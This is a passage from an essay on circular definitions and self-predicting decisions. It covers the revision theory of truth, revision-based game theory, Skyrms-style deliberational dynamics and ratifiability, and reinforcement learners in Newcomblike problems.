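The contraction condition is thus sufficient but not necessary. It must also hold everywhere, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so it rules out systems like tanh(2z), whose slope is 2 at the origin. They add that certifying the constant for a complex simulator is difficult in practice.

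### What each reading can answer

The equilibrium reading can be used to make predictions even when nobody can observe the process. Bongers and colleagues mention the study of single cells, where techniques such as RNA sequencing destroy the cell, so no one can measure the same cell twice. A snapshot of many cells at rest still provides information about the equilibrium equations. If those equations are labelled correctly and the intervened system settles at a unique state, one can predict the effect of a sustained intervention without knowing the lags, update order or starting point. But one has to assume the stability, because it can't be checked from the equations. As the loop with coefficients of 2 showed, a unique solution is no evidence that the process converges to it.

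The dynamic reading is necessary for answering questions about one-off changes and about whether a system will reach a resting point, which one it will reach if there are several, and how long it will take. This requires much more information, and a wrong guess about the update order or step size can give a wrong answer even if every equation is correct.

Both readings apply to the decision equation once we separate the agent's output, a, from its model of that output, m:

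a = F(m)

m = a

The student from the previous section starts her exercise with probability 0.2 + 0.5m and normally settles at 0.4. If a coach convinces her every day that she is certain to start, which is do(m = 1), she starts with probability 0.7 each day. If the coach convinces her only once, and she afterwards expects whatever her last probability was, the probabilities fall from 0.7 back towards 0.4 and are exactly the outputs of nested simulation from the guess 1. A starting guess is in effect a one-off intervention on the agent's self-model, which is why the equilibrium reading does not include it.

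The parallel between the two kinds of process is limited. In an economy, every step actually happens, and households consume what they receive at each one. In nested simulation, only the outermost output becomes an action. An economy that hasn't reached equilibrium can keep adjusting, but an agent that stops at depth three acts on its third output, however far that is from the limit.

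## Circular definitions revised from every starting guess, 1982 to 2018

Nested simulation needs a starting guess, which the decision equation does not contain, and its answer often depends on that guess. Logicians had the same problem with the word "true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently conceived what is now called the revision theory of truth, which they and Nuel Belnap published in 1982. Their remedy is to run the process from every possible guess and accept only the results that eventually hold in every run.

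A definition is circular if it uses the very word it defines. Logicians have usually banned such definitions, because one can't apply them without already knowing what the word covers. Gupta and Belnap defended them in a 1993 book. Given a guess about what the word covers, we can use the definition to work out what the word would cover if that guess were right. The definition therefore provides a rule for turning one guess into another, just as F does for an agent's output. Gupta and Belnap call the guesses hypotheses. They identify the word's meaning with the revision rule and consider the whole pattern of revisions, in which no single hypothesis has a special position.

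### Sentences about their own truth

The definition of "true" consists of all the statements of the form "'p' is true if and only if p". To revise a hypothesis about which sentences are true, we assume it, work out what would then hold, and take the result as the new hypothesis.

The liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If we guess that it is true, its claim is false, so revision makes it untrue. The next revision makes it true again, and its value alternates forever, like the swap. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", keeps whatever value we guess, like the identity.

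Other self-referential sentences settle without trouble. The encyclopedia gives an example with three sentences:

- P: Q is true or R is true.
- Q: P is true.
- R: P is not true.

Suppose we start by guessing that all three are false.

| Stage | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | true | true | false |
| 4 | true | true | false |

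The other seven guesses lead to the same result in three revisions or fewer. After one revision, exactly one of Q and R is true, because they are opposite claims about P. That makes P true at the second revision, and Q and R settle at the third. Informal reasoning follows the same steps. P must be either true or not, so one of Q and R is true, and therefore P is true.

A sentence is categorically true if it settles on "true" from every guess, as P and Q do here. The liar and the truth-teller are neither categorically true nor categorically false, but that doesn't give them a third value in between. Under the theory, every hypothesis makes the liar either true or untrue, but the concept of truth can't determine which.

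### Hypotheses that recur

Gupta, in *Finite Circular Definitions*, works out the theory for definitions that need only finitely many revisions. Let G be a predicate with a circular definition. A hypothesis h is a set of things to which G might apply, and δ(h) is the set of things that satisfy the definition if G applies to exactly the members of h. A hypothesis is reflexive if revision eventually brings it back, so that

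h = δᵖ(h) for some p > 0,

where δᵖ means p revisions in a row. The fixed points are the hypotheses for which p = 1 works. A definition is finite if, whatever the facts are, there is some number of revisions after which every hypothesis has turned into a reflexive one. And a sentence is valid, given the facts, if it is true under all the reflexive hypotheses. The others drop out because the process leaves them and never returns.

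A finite definition has an initial number, the smallest number of revisions that turns every hypothesis into a reflexive one, and a cyclic number, the length of the longest cycle. For an agent, we can read the initial number as the depth of simulation it needs and the cyclic number as the longest period over which its choice can cycle. P, Q and R have initial number 3 and cyclic number 1. Among the maps with two actions, the constants have 1 and 1, the identity has 0 and 1, and the swap has 0 and 2.

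Once the agent has reached the initial number, the cutoff depth no longer affects the set of outputs from all guesses. Each reflexive hypothesis is the revision of another one or of itself, so another level of simulation only reshuffles them. For the man in Damascus, an extra level only changes which guess leads to which city.

Validity treats cycles and fixed points alike. The earlier map with three actions swaps A and B and maps C to itself. The fixed-point reading gives C as the only answer. But A and B also recur, so "the agent does C" is not valid, and neither is any other claim about which action the agent takes.

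Gupta proves that for any finite definition in first-order logic, one pair of numbers works whatever the facts are, so an agent could choose its depth before knowing them. He argues by contradiction. If for every depth some situation had a longer run of hypotheses with no repeat, then by the compactness theorem a single situation would have an endless run with no repeat, and the definition would not be finite.

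He also describes rules for reasoning with these definitions, in which each line of a proof has a stage number. If something satisfies the definition at stage i, we can infer that G applies to it at stage i + 1, and vice versa. Within a stage, ordinary logic applies. From "he stays in Damascus" at stage 4 we can infer "he flees" at stage 5, but we can't infer both at the same stage, so the reasoning produces no contradiction. For finite definitions, the rules prove exactly the sentences that are valid whatever the facts are.

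### Recognising a finite definition

With a fixed list of m actions, every definition of a single choice is finite, since the outputs must repeat within m steps. In general, no method can determine whether a definition is finite. Gupta proves this by building definitions that work as counters. Starting from the empty set, each revision adds the next number, giving {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. Once the set includes a number that passes a certain test, the next revision empties it. If 3 is the first number to pass, the hypotheses repeat in a cycle of five. If no number passes, the set grows forever and none of these hypotheses recurs. The test can be whether a number encodes a proof of a given formula. A method for recognising finite definitions could then be used to identify which formulas have proofs, and logicians have long known that no method can do that.

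If a definition is finite, a systematic search for a proof of that will eventually succeed and supply bounds on the two numbers. Otherwise the search may go on forever, and the searcher can never be sure that it will. Maricarmen Martinez found a large class of definitions that are always finite, namely definitions of a one-place predicate that use only identity, names and one-place predicates. Definitions can fail to be finite when they use relations such as "comes directly after", which let each revision reach one item further along an endless series.

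Negating a definition's condition can also destroy its finiteness. Under one of Gupta's definitions, G applies to everything by the second revision, whatever the starting guess. Negating its condition gives a definition that, for the natural numbers, produces the empty set, then everything except 0, then {1}, then everything except 0 and 2, then {1, 3}, and so on without repeating. So an agent can't assume that it will settle just because an agent following exactly the opposite rule does.

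### Starting from "undefined"

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth starts with every sentence undefined instead of with a guess, and gives a sentence a value only when the values already assigned determine it. Assigned values never change, so the process cannot oscillate, and it ends at the least fixed point. This amounts to reading the definition of truth as the limit of a process with a privileged starting point.

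The liar and the truth-teller never receive a value this way, which seems reasonable. But on most versions of the theory, P, Q and R don't receive one either, because Q and R can't get a value until P has one, and P can't get one until Q or R does.

An example of Gupta's shows what goes wrong. G applies to a if G applies to a or b, and G applies to b if it applies to neither. Nothing else is ever G. Read as a decision, the definition describes an agent that does a if it expects to do at least one of the two acts, and does b if it expects to do neither. Revision turns any hypothesis that contains a or b into {a}. It turns the empty hypothesis into {b}, which the next revision turns into {a}. Every hypothesis therefore leads to {a} within two revisions, so it is valid that the agent does a and, provided the acts are distinct, that it does not do b.

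Supervaluation, a permissive version of Kripke's method, can start with the status of both acts undefined. It tries every way of filling these gaps and keeps only what comes out the same each time. Here some fillings give {a} and others give {b}, so the status of both acts remains undefined. The next stage tries the same fillings and gets the same result, so the least fixed point does not select a.

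After one revision we know that the outcome is {a} or {b}, both of which lead to {a}. Revision preserves this knowledge because it tracks whole hypotheses. Supervaluation only records what it has settled about a and b separately, so it can't represent that exactly one of them is in the set. It therefore keeps testing the empty set long after that is no longer a possible output.

Tracking whole hypotheses takes more runs, because k possible acts give 2ᵏ starting sets, whereas the simpler versions of Kripke's method need only one run. Gupta and Belnap nonetheless think that starting from undefined loses too much. In one popular version, "Every sentence is either true or not true" comes out undefined even in a language without any self-reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kremer (2010) found in reply that several other versions of the three-valued approach avoid this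 result. His reply weakens the general objection, but it doesn't answer Gupta's example against supervaluation.

### After infinitely many revisions

Some sentences need more than any finite number of revisions to come out true. Imagine an endless list in which the first sentence is a logical truth and every later one is "The sentence before this one is true". Let B be the sentence "Every sentence on the list is true". If we begin by guessing that all of these sentences are false, each revision makes one more sentence on the list true. B should surely come out true in the end, but at every finite stage some sentence on the list is still false, so B remains false.

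Revision theorists therefore add a stage ω, which comes after all the finite stages, and continue revising at ω + 1, ω + 2 and beyond. A sentence whose value has settled before a limit stage such as ω keeps that value there. Every sentence on the list is therefore true at ω, and B is true from ω + 1 onwards.

The liar, however, has not settled by stage ω, and its earlier values give no reason to prefer true or false. One could make all unsettled sentences false, or return them to their values in the original guess. Gupta and Belnap's book allows any choice, so one guess can lead to many different sequences, and a categorically true sentence must settle on "true" in all of them. The book therefore treats these arbitrary choices as it treats starting guesses, by considering every possibility.

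It also means that the hypothesis at ω can make both the liar and its negation true, since both are unsettled. The next revision corrects this, but it can happen again at every later limit stage. Gupta and Belnap therefore define two theories. T* requires a sentence to settle permanently, so the principle that a sentence's negation is true exactly when the sentence isn't does not hold in it. T# allows disturbances that last only finitely many steps after a limit stage, and the principle holds there.

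But T# has its own difficulty, which appears when the first sentence of the endless list is changed to "Some sentence on this list is not true". If all the sentences on the list are true at ω, the first is false at ω + 1, the second at ω + 2, and so on down the list, with only one sentence false at each stage. Because each sentence is false only briefly, T# accepts them all. It therefore accepts that some sentence on the list isn't true while accepting, one by one, that each of them is.

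Something similar can happen with decisions. Take the agent from the first section that does half as much as it expects to do, unless it expects to do nothing, in which case it does everything. Its output p at an infinite stage is defined as the limit of the outputs before it. Starting from a guess of 1, p shrinks towards 0, is exactly 0 at ω, jumps to 1 at ω + 1 and starts shrinking again. The claim "p < 0.1" passes under T#, because it is false for only four steps after each infinite stage. The same claim with any smaller positive bound, such as 0.01, also passes. But "p > 0" passes too, because it is false only at the infinite stages, and no number satisfies all these claims. Under T*, none of them passes.

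Gupta and Belnap leave open which theory is better. An agent can run only the finite stages anyway, and the complexity of the infinite process is another reason to stop there. Bruni (2015), in *Some Remarks on the Finite Theory of Revision*, cites a result by Philip Welch that the infinite process can define sets of very high complexity (at least Δ¹₂, well beyond the set of truths of arithmetic) whatever rule is used at infinite stages. For finite definitions, stopping at the finite stages loses nothing by the standard of T#, which, as Gupta notes, accepts exactly the sentences that are valid in his sense. T* can be stricter even for finite definitions, because an arbitrary choice at an infinite stage can bring back a hypothesis that revision had eliminated.

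### Rational choice as a circular definition

Around 2000, André Chapuis and Gupta applied this machinery to games. Chapuis (2003), in *An Application of Circular Definitions*, sees the interdependence of the players' decisions as the main obstacle to defining a rational choice, and credits the economist Carl Kaysen with having noticed it in an early review of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The revision theorists accept the interdependence and write it into the definition:

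An action is rational for a player if and only if it is her best reply to an action that is rational for her opponent.

Bruni's *Course notes on finite games and rational choice* (2018) explains how revision works in strict two-player games, where each player always has a single best reply to the other's action. A hypothesis assigns one action to each player, and revision simultaneously replaces each player's action with the best reply to the other's.

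Suppose Ann and Ben are each going to restaurant A or restaurant B. Ann prefers A wherever Ben goes (utility 2 for A, 1 for B), and Ben only wants to be where Ann is (utility 1 if he is, 0 if he isn't).

| Guess (Ann, Ben) | After one revision | After two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | A, A | A, A |
| A, B | A, A | A, A |
| B, A | A, B | A, A |
| B, B | A, B | A, A |

Every guess leads, within two revisions, to both of them eating at A, so the circular definition gives a result as definite as any ordinary definition would. The pair (A, A) is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing only her own action. Bruni proves that in strict games the fixed points of revision are exactly the Nash equilibria in which no player randomises.

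He goes on to claim, wrongly, that every strict game has such an equilibrium. Suppose that Death has no appointment book and chooses a city by the same kind of reasoning as the man. Death's best reply is to go where the man is, and the man's is to go where Death isn't. If the hypothesis puts both in Damascus, revision sends the man to Aleppo, then Death after him, then the man back to Damascus, then Death back as well. This cycle passes through all four combinations, so there is no fixed point. Bruni's proof relies on a theorem that guarantees a fixed set of actions, but that set can be empty or contain all four actions, and neither gives one action for each player.

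Two equilibria cause a different problem. In another of Bruni's examples, two prisoners can each confess or keep quiet, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 confesses | Player 2 keeps quiet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 confesses | −5, −5 | −3, −10 |
| Player 1 keeps quiet | −10, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does best by doing what the other does, so both confessing and both keeping quiet are equilibria. If the starting guess is that only prisoner 1 confesses, revision makes prisoner 1 keep quiet and prisoner 2 confess, since each replies to the other's guessed move. The next revision swaps them back. Each of the four combinations therefore recurs from some starting guess, and no claim about what either prisoner does is valid. Even the claim that they do the same thing isn't valid, although it holds in both equilibria.

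### Ties and trembling hands

If a player has several equally good replies, revision no longer gives a single action. Bruni illustrates this with a game in which player 1 chooses the column, player 2 chooses the row, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 1 plays a1 | Player 1 plays a2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 2 plays b1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 2 plays b2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Player 2 plays b3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |

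Both (a1, b2) and (a1, b3) are equilibria, and player 2 gets 2 from either reply to a1. Bruni lets revision return both replies, which leaves player 2 undecided. A standard way to break such ties in game theory is to assume that players have a "trembling hand" and occasionally take an action they didn't intend. If player 1 means to play a1 but plays a2 by mistake, player 2 gets 1 from b2 and 0 from b3, so even a small chance of this mistake favours b2. With ties broken this way, player 2 replies with b2 whatever player 1 does, and every guess leads to (a1, b2) within two revisions.

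An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it survives the possibility of small mistakes. In *A rational way of playing*, Bruni and Sillari (2018) extend Gupta's approach to games with ties and prove that in two-player games the trembling-hand perfect equilibria correspond precisely to a property definable in terms of revision. So the revision account can reproduce one of the best-known refinements of Nash equilibrium. Chapuis might not count this as progress, because he objects to refinements that get around interdependence by assuming that players may be irrational, and he wants an account that also covers players who never make mistakes.

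Both of the prisoners' equilibria are strict, so each player would lose a definite amount by switching. A small enough chance of a mistake cannot make up for that loss, so trembles rule out neither equilibrium, and both are trembling-hand perfect.

### When the guesses disagree

Quantifying over all starting guesses deals with the objection that the limit reading rests on an arbitrary choice. An agent that reports only what is valid will never present an artefact of its starting point as a conclusion, but it will often have nothing to report. This is tolerable in a theory of truth, since nobody has to give the liar sentence a value. A prisoner, however, must either confess or keep quiet, and a definition of rational choice that permits both doesn't settle which he should do.

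One way out is to count the starting guess as part of what determines truth. In a 1993 book on truth, Aladdin Yaqūb argued that the facts outside language don't determine what is true by themselves, because revision can settle it only after someone posits an initial hypothesis. Gupta and Belnap hold that those facts are enough. On their view, the truth-teller's truth depends on the hypothesis, and there is nothing further to find out. Their view is more natural for sentences, because no starting hypothesis about the truth-teller is better justified than its opposite.

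Agents are different because their starting guesses often come from past experience. If two diners have met at restaurant A every week for years, each has good reason to start from A, and an analysis that gives B equal weight discards that information.

The verdict also depends on which guesses count as possible. If the prisoners are exact copies and know it, they can rule out every guess in which they act differently. Only the two equilibria then recur, and it becomes valid that they do the same thing. The order of revision matters too, as it did for Poole and Crowley's networks. If player 1 revises first and player 2 then replies to the revised action, the guess that only player 1 confesses leads to both keeping quiet, and the guess that only player 2 confesses leads to both confessing. The cycle disappears, even though the payoffs and the definition of a rational action haven't changed.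 Neither change settles which equilibrium the prisoners should choose. Both would be better off keeping quiet, at −2 each rather than −5 each, but revision compares only one player's alternatives at a time, so it never compares the two equilibria.

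## Deliberation as a step-by-step process, 1984 to 2021

In the revision theory of games, each player jumps straight to the best reply. Philosophers of decision had earlier worked out a more gradual process, in which an agent assigns a probability to each of its own possible acts and adjusts these probabilities in small steps. Each adjustment gives the agent new evidence about the world, and this evidence can change which act looks best.

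### How a decision can be evidence

The idea grew out of a dispute over Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if he expected the agent to take that box alone.

In evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the payoff one should expect on learning that one will do it. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) works through a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right nine times out of ten. Under this theory, taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Under causal decision theory, one should take both, because the money is already in the box or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

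Ellery Eells argued that evidential and causal decision theory would agree after enough reflection. Whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires (Eells called this knowledge a metatickle) therefore already has all the evidence its act could provide, so taking one box gives it no further evidence that the million is there.

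In 1984 Eells turned this into a theory of deliberation. In Sobel's description (*Metatickles and Ratificationism*, 1986), the agent takes its own tentative inclination into account, adjusts it, and repeats this until its desires, beliefs and inclinations reach a steady state. This applies the limit reading to a whole state of mind. Sobel objects that even if the process removes the misleading evidence, it need not settle on the right act.

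A model by Brian Skyrms shows how this can happen. Let q be the agent's probability of taking both boxes. As Huttegger explains it, Skyrms assumes that the evidential link between the act and the million weakens continuously as the agent becomes surer of what it will do, and disappears at q = 0 and q = 1. For illustration, suppose the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both by 3.2q(1 − q), which is 0.8 when q is 0.5. Taking one box looks better as long as this difference is above 0.001, because $1,000,000 times the difference then exceeds the extra $1,000 from taking both.

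An undecided agent therefore leans towards one box. As q falls, the link weakens, and at q = 0.0003 the two options are level. Below that, taking both looks better and q rises again. So the agent settles at 99.97% sure that it will take one box. An agent ends up taking both only if it starts out at least 99.97% sure that it will. Huttegger accepts this result for Skyrms's model, but he constructs other models of deliberation in which the evidential agent eventually settles on taking both. He finds that conflict remains only where agents expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their decisions.

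### Rules that seek the good

Skyrms developed the general theory in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives a summary. The agent's state of indecision assigns a probability to each act, and the utility of the status quo is the average of the acts' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. At each stage the agent works out these utilities and adjusts its probabilities by a rule. A rule seeks the good if

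- it raises the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and
- it raises the total probability of the acts that are better than the status quo, if there are any.

A deliberational equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Pacuit notes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that all rules that seek the good have the same equilibria. These equilibria are the states in which no act is better than the status quo.

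Skyrms mostly used two rules. The Nash rule, which comes from John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, gives each act a bonus equal to its advantage over the status quo, or zero if it has none:

new P(A) = (c·P(A) + bonus of A) / (c + sum of all bonuses),

where a larger c makes the agent more cautious. The Darwin rule comes from evolutionary game theory:

new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo).

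The Darwin rule requires positive utilities. It also can't raise an act's probability from 0, so it seeks the good only if every act starts with a positive probability.

Harper writes that when the feedback is continuous, a rule that seeks the good will lead to an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the agent may not reach it. For example, the man in Damascus values survival at $1,000, can flee for $1, and starts out 90% sure that he will stay. Under the Nash rule with c = 1, his probability of staying goes from 0.9 to 0.001, then to 0.999, and keeps alternating. With c = 1,000, it goes to 0.52, then 0.51, and converges to the equilibrium at 0.5005. The Darwin rule gets there in two steps, via 0.5025, if we add 1 to every utility to keep them positive.

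So the choice of rule affects whether deliberation reaches an equilibrium, but not where the equilibria are. The Nash rule also depends on the unit of account, which shouldn't matter to a rational agent. Counting in thousands of dollars instead of dollars has the same effect as raising c from 1 to 1,000.

### Smoothing and damping

The effect of step size is easier to see in a smoothed version of the Damascus problem. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and ignore the cost of fleeing. If the man thinks he will stay with probability p, staying is worth 1 − p and fleeing is worth p. Suppose he leans towards the better act instead of choosing it outright:

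F(p) = 1/(1 + exp(k(2p − 1))).

Here k measures how sharply he responds to the difference. At k = 0 he ignores it and F is always 0.5, while at very large k he almost always goes to the city that looks safer. For every k, the only fixed point is 0.5. The slope there is −k/2, so by the slope test the fixed point attracts nearby guesses when k is below 2 and repels them when k is above 2.

The table starts from certainty that he will stay. In the last column, he moves only halfway from p to F(p) at each step.

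| Step | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 4, half steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.509 |
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.979 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.021 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.979 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.486 | 0.021 | 0.501 |

With k = 4 and full steps, he alternates forever between p values of about 0.979 and 0.021. If we write z for 2p − 1, the map becomes −tanh(2z), which is the S-shaped map of the econometric section with its sign reversed. The outer resting points of the S-shaped map, z = ±0.957, are now the two values he alternates between.

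Damping replaces F with a map that moves only a fraction d of the way:

new p = (1 − d)p + dF(p).

If d is above 0, the damped update leaves p unchanged exactly when F(p) = p, so damping doesn't move the fixed point or create new ones. But it changes the slope there to 1 − d(1 + k/2). For k = 4 the slope is 1 − 3d, which lies between −1 and 1 when d is between 0 and 2/3. The slope test guarantees convergence only from nearby guesses, but here p converges from every guess because each step brings it strictly closer to 0.5. With d = 0.8, he ends up alternating between about 0.76 and 0.24.

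In general, d must be below 4/(2 + k). For k = 1,000 that is about 0.004, so a man who responds this sharply has to change his mind very slowly. Damping cannot stabilize every fixed point. If F has a slope s above 1 at the fixed point, the damped slope is 1 + d(s − 1), which is also above 1. The agent who follows the majority of three copies to a restaurant therefore still moves away from even odds, but more slowly.

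### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, took another approach to Newcomb's problem. He proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that are optimal if chosen. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of B once the agent has learned that it will do A. Then

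A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice. An agent that has learned it will take just one box expects that box to contain the million, and would then prefer to take the other box's $1,000 too.

A ratifiable act is in effect a fixed point of F, with ties allowed, so Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability amounts to treating a decision as a fixed point. Skyrms's dynamics is the corresponding step-by-step process of deliberation.

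In Skyrms's Mean Demon problem, a variant of Death in Damascus, a demon predicts the agent's act and penalises the agent only if the prediction is correct, by 50 for act 1 and by 100 for act 2. Neither act is ratifiable. If the agent also knows that it will maximise expected utility, the only probabilities it can consistently assign to its acts are 2/3 for act 1 and 1/3 for act 2, which give both acts an expected utility of −33.3.

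Skyrms says that an agent who doesn't look ahead may never converge to a decision in such cases. An agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well do whatever has the highest expected utility now, despite anticipating regret. This amounts to nested simulation cut off at depth one, with the agent's current credences as the starting guess.

### Coming to rest undecided

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, used Skyrms's dynamics to defend the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In an example he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worth 8.9. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. His credence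 that he is one is 0.9 if he presses and 0 if he doesn't. Once he is sure he will press, pressing is worth −89 (Arntzenius prints −80), and once he is sure he won't, it is worth 10, so he regrets either decision as soon as he makes it.

If Johnny's credence in pressing is r, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9r, and pressing is worth 10 − 99r. Deliberation comes to rest where this is zero, at r = 10/99, or about 0.101. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but at those credences pressing would still be worth 1.)

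Johnny must still either press the button or not, and an equilibrium at 0.101 is neither of those acts. Arntzenius tentatively replies that a mixed decision is just the set of credences a rational agent has in its acts when deliberation ends. His theory then evaluates credences without determining which act to perform, which he concedes is odd.

He does not want to treat 0.101 as an instruction to randomise. He says that people rarely have a suitable chance device, and that if they did, choosing its setting would be a different decision problem. Skyrms adds that randomising may have a downside, and that a predictor may foresee the result.

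James M. Joyce gives a more permissive answer. According to Huttegger, Joyce argues for deliberating on the grounds that agents should decide only when they have taken in all the available information. In the Damascus case, this means deliberating until the probability of staying reaches 0.5005. The two cities are then equally good, and according to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce allows the man to choose either one or to toss a coin of any bias.

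Soares and Levinstein prefer a mental coin whose bias matches the man's credences. If he often faced such choices and predictably stayed 90% of the time, he would be ignoring evidence about himself by holding a credence of 0.5005. Joyce's permission has the same problem. A man who always stays when indifferent can learn that he does, and he will then no longer be indifferent. The equilibrium lasts only if he can't predict how he will break the tie.

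But Death can predict it, so the man dies wherever he goes. At equilibrium he values his position at $499.50, as if he had an even chance of surviving, although he knows that Death is never wrong. Deliberation has removed the conflict between his self-model and his preferences, but that value is still inaccurate.

### Where deliberation starts

When there are several equilibria, the starting credence can determine which one the agent reaches. Skyrms's essay also describes a Nice Demon, who predicts the act and rewards the agent for doing as predicted. The reward is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, and both acts are ratifiable. If the agent's credence in act 1 is p, the expected value of act 1 is p and that of act 2 is 2(1 − p), so they are equal at p = 2/3. An agent that starts at p = 0.9, as in Skyrms's example, moves towards act 1 and gets 1, while one that starts at 0.6 moves towards act 2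 and gets 2.

Arntzenius avoids this by dropping the process. He says an ideally rational person would never be in a state from which deliberation had to start, so the dynamics is only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. He also says such a person is always in an equilibrium whose utility is at least as high as any other's, which selects act 2. This adds a ranking by utility to the fixed-point reading. FixDT, a later theory, also chooses among fixed points without iterating.

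The ranking helps less in games, because the players may rank the equilibria differently. If each plays their part in their own favourite, the combined result may not be an equilibrium. Skyrms instead assumes the players start from the same known credences and know one another's rules, so each can run the other's deliberation as well as their own. Their deliberational equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the game, but which one they reach depends on their shared starting point.

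Harper's first example is a game with a threat that isn't credible. Player 1 can comply or defy, and player 2 can carry out the threat or back down.

| | Player 2 carries out the threat | Player 2 backs down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 complies | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Player 1 defies | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Player 2 would never gain by carrying out the threat, but if player 1 believes it and complies, player 2 loses nothing by making it. From even odds, six steps of the Darwin rule raise the probability of defying to 0.89 and that of backing down to 0.98. But the rule doesn't reliably eliminate empty threats, contrary to Harper's claim that deliberation reaches this equilibrium from any start at which player 2 is not certain to carry out the threat. If defying starts at 0.01 and backing down at 0.1, the probability of defying falls to about a fifth of its value at each step. Player 2 then has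 almost no reason to back down, and deliberation settles with player 1 complying and the probability of backing down at about 0.101.

Harper also uses this game to examine what kind of learning deliberation is. Suppose that player 1 treats each shift in her own probabilities as ordinary evidence about player 2, so that the probability of each reply given each of her acts stays fixed. Matching the second and third steps of deliberation from even odds would then require the probability that player 2 backs down if player 1 defies to be 1.2, which is impossible. Skyrms had anticipated a difficulty of this kind, because in deliberation "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". He relied on more general conditions for coherent learning, which don't require these conditional probabilities to stay fixed.

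In Harper's next game, player 1 can take a safe 0.6 or play L or R. If she plays L or R, player 2 chooses l or r without seeing which she played, and does better by matching l to L and r to R. For player 1, L is worth 1 against l and 0 against r, while R is worth 0.8 against l and 0.2 against r. Deliberation starts with L and R equally probable, and l and r equally probable. L and R are then each worth 0.5, so player 1 moves towards the safe option. L and R stay equally probable, so player 2 has no reason to prefer l or r, and player 1 ends up taking the safe option.

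Harper thinks that rational players would reach L and l. If player 1 settled on R, player 2 would work this out and reply with r, leaving player 1 with 0.2 instead of 0.6. So R can't be part of a solution, and a player 2 who has to move should infer L and reply with l, which makes L worth 1. Getting this result from Skyrms's dynamics would require showing that rational players wouldn't start from even odds, and Harper suspects that this would bring back the classical reasoning about games that the dynamics was meant to do without. His objection seems right to me only if the players can use such reasoning, because an agent that can't rule out R has no reason to abandon even odds.

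### Learning from experience

Skyrms later studied agents who treat each round of deliberation as a trial. After N rounds in which act A has looked best n times, and with m possible acts, the agent sets

P(A) = (n + 1)/(N + m).

This is damping with steps that shrink, because each new round changes the average less. It can handle the original Damascus problem, where the man always prefers the city that looks better and no fixed fraction d makes him settle. His probability of staying goes 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on, and converges to 0.5005.

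The rounds can also be real choices with real rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where outcomes depend on the agent's policy (its probabilities of taking each action) as well as on the action taken. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car, whatever it does that day, because they know that cars of its type are timid.

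Their agents are value-based, meaning that they estimate the reward from each action and use the estimates to choose. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but tries another with small probability ε. A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/temperature). For two cities and accurate estimates, this is the smoothed response described above, with k equal to the value of survival divided by the temperature, so k grows as the temperature falls.

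Bell and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it almost always takes an action whose estimate is highest or nearly so. It also assumes that if the agent's policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. Any policy to which such an agent converges is strongly ratifiable: every action the agent takes under it has the highest expected reward, given that policy. Otherwise a better action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the agent would move away from the policy. The theorem is the counterpart, for learners, of the proof that a limit of nested simulation must be a fixed point if F is continuous.

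In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. Only the policy of always taking both is strongly ratifiable, so the agent can't converge to the best policy. An agent that stops exploring can avoid this result, because it no longer learns about actions it doesn't take. A weaker theorem requires only that the actions the policy still takes be equally good, so every policy that always takes the same action meets the requirement, including always taking one box.

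Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to cases with several best replies, to prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. In Death in Damascus, that policy is to go to each city with probability 0.5. An ε-greedy agent with a small ε can't converge there, because it always strongly favours one city.

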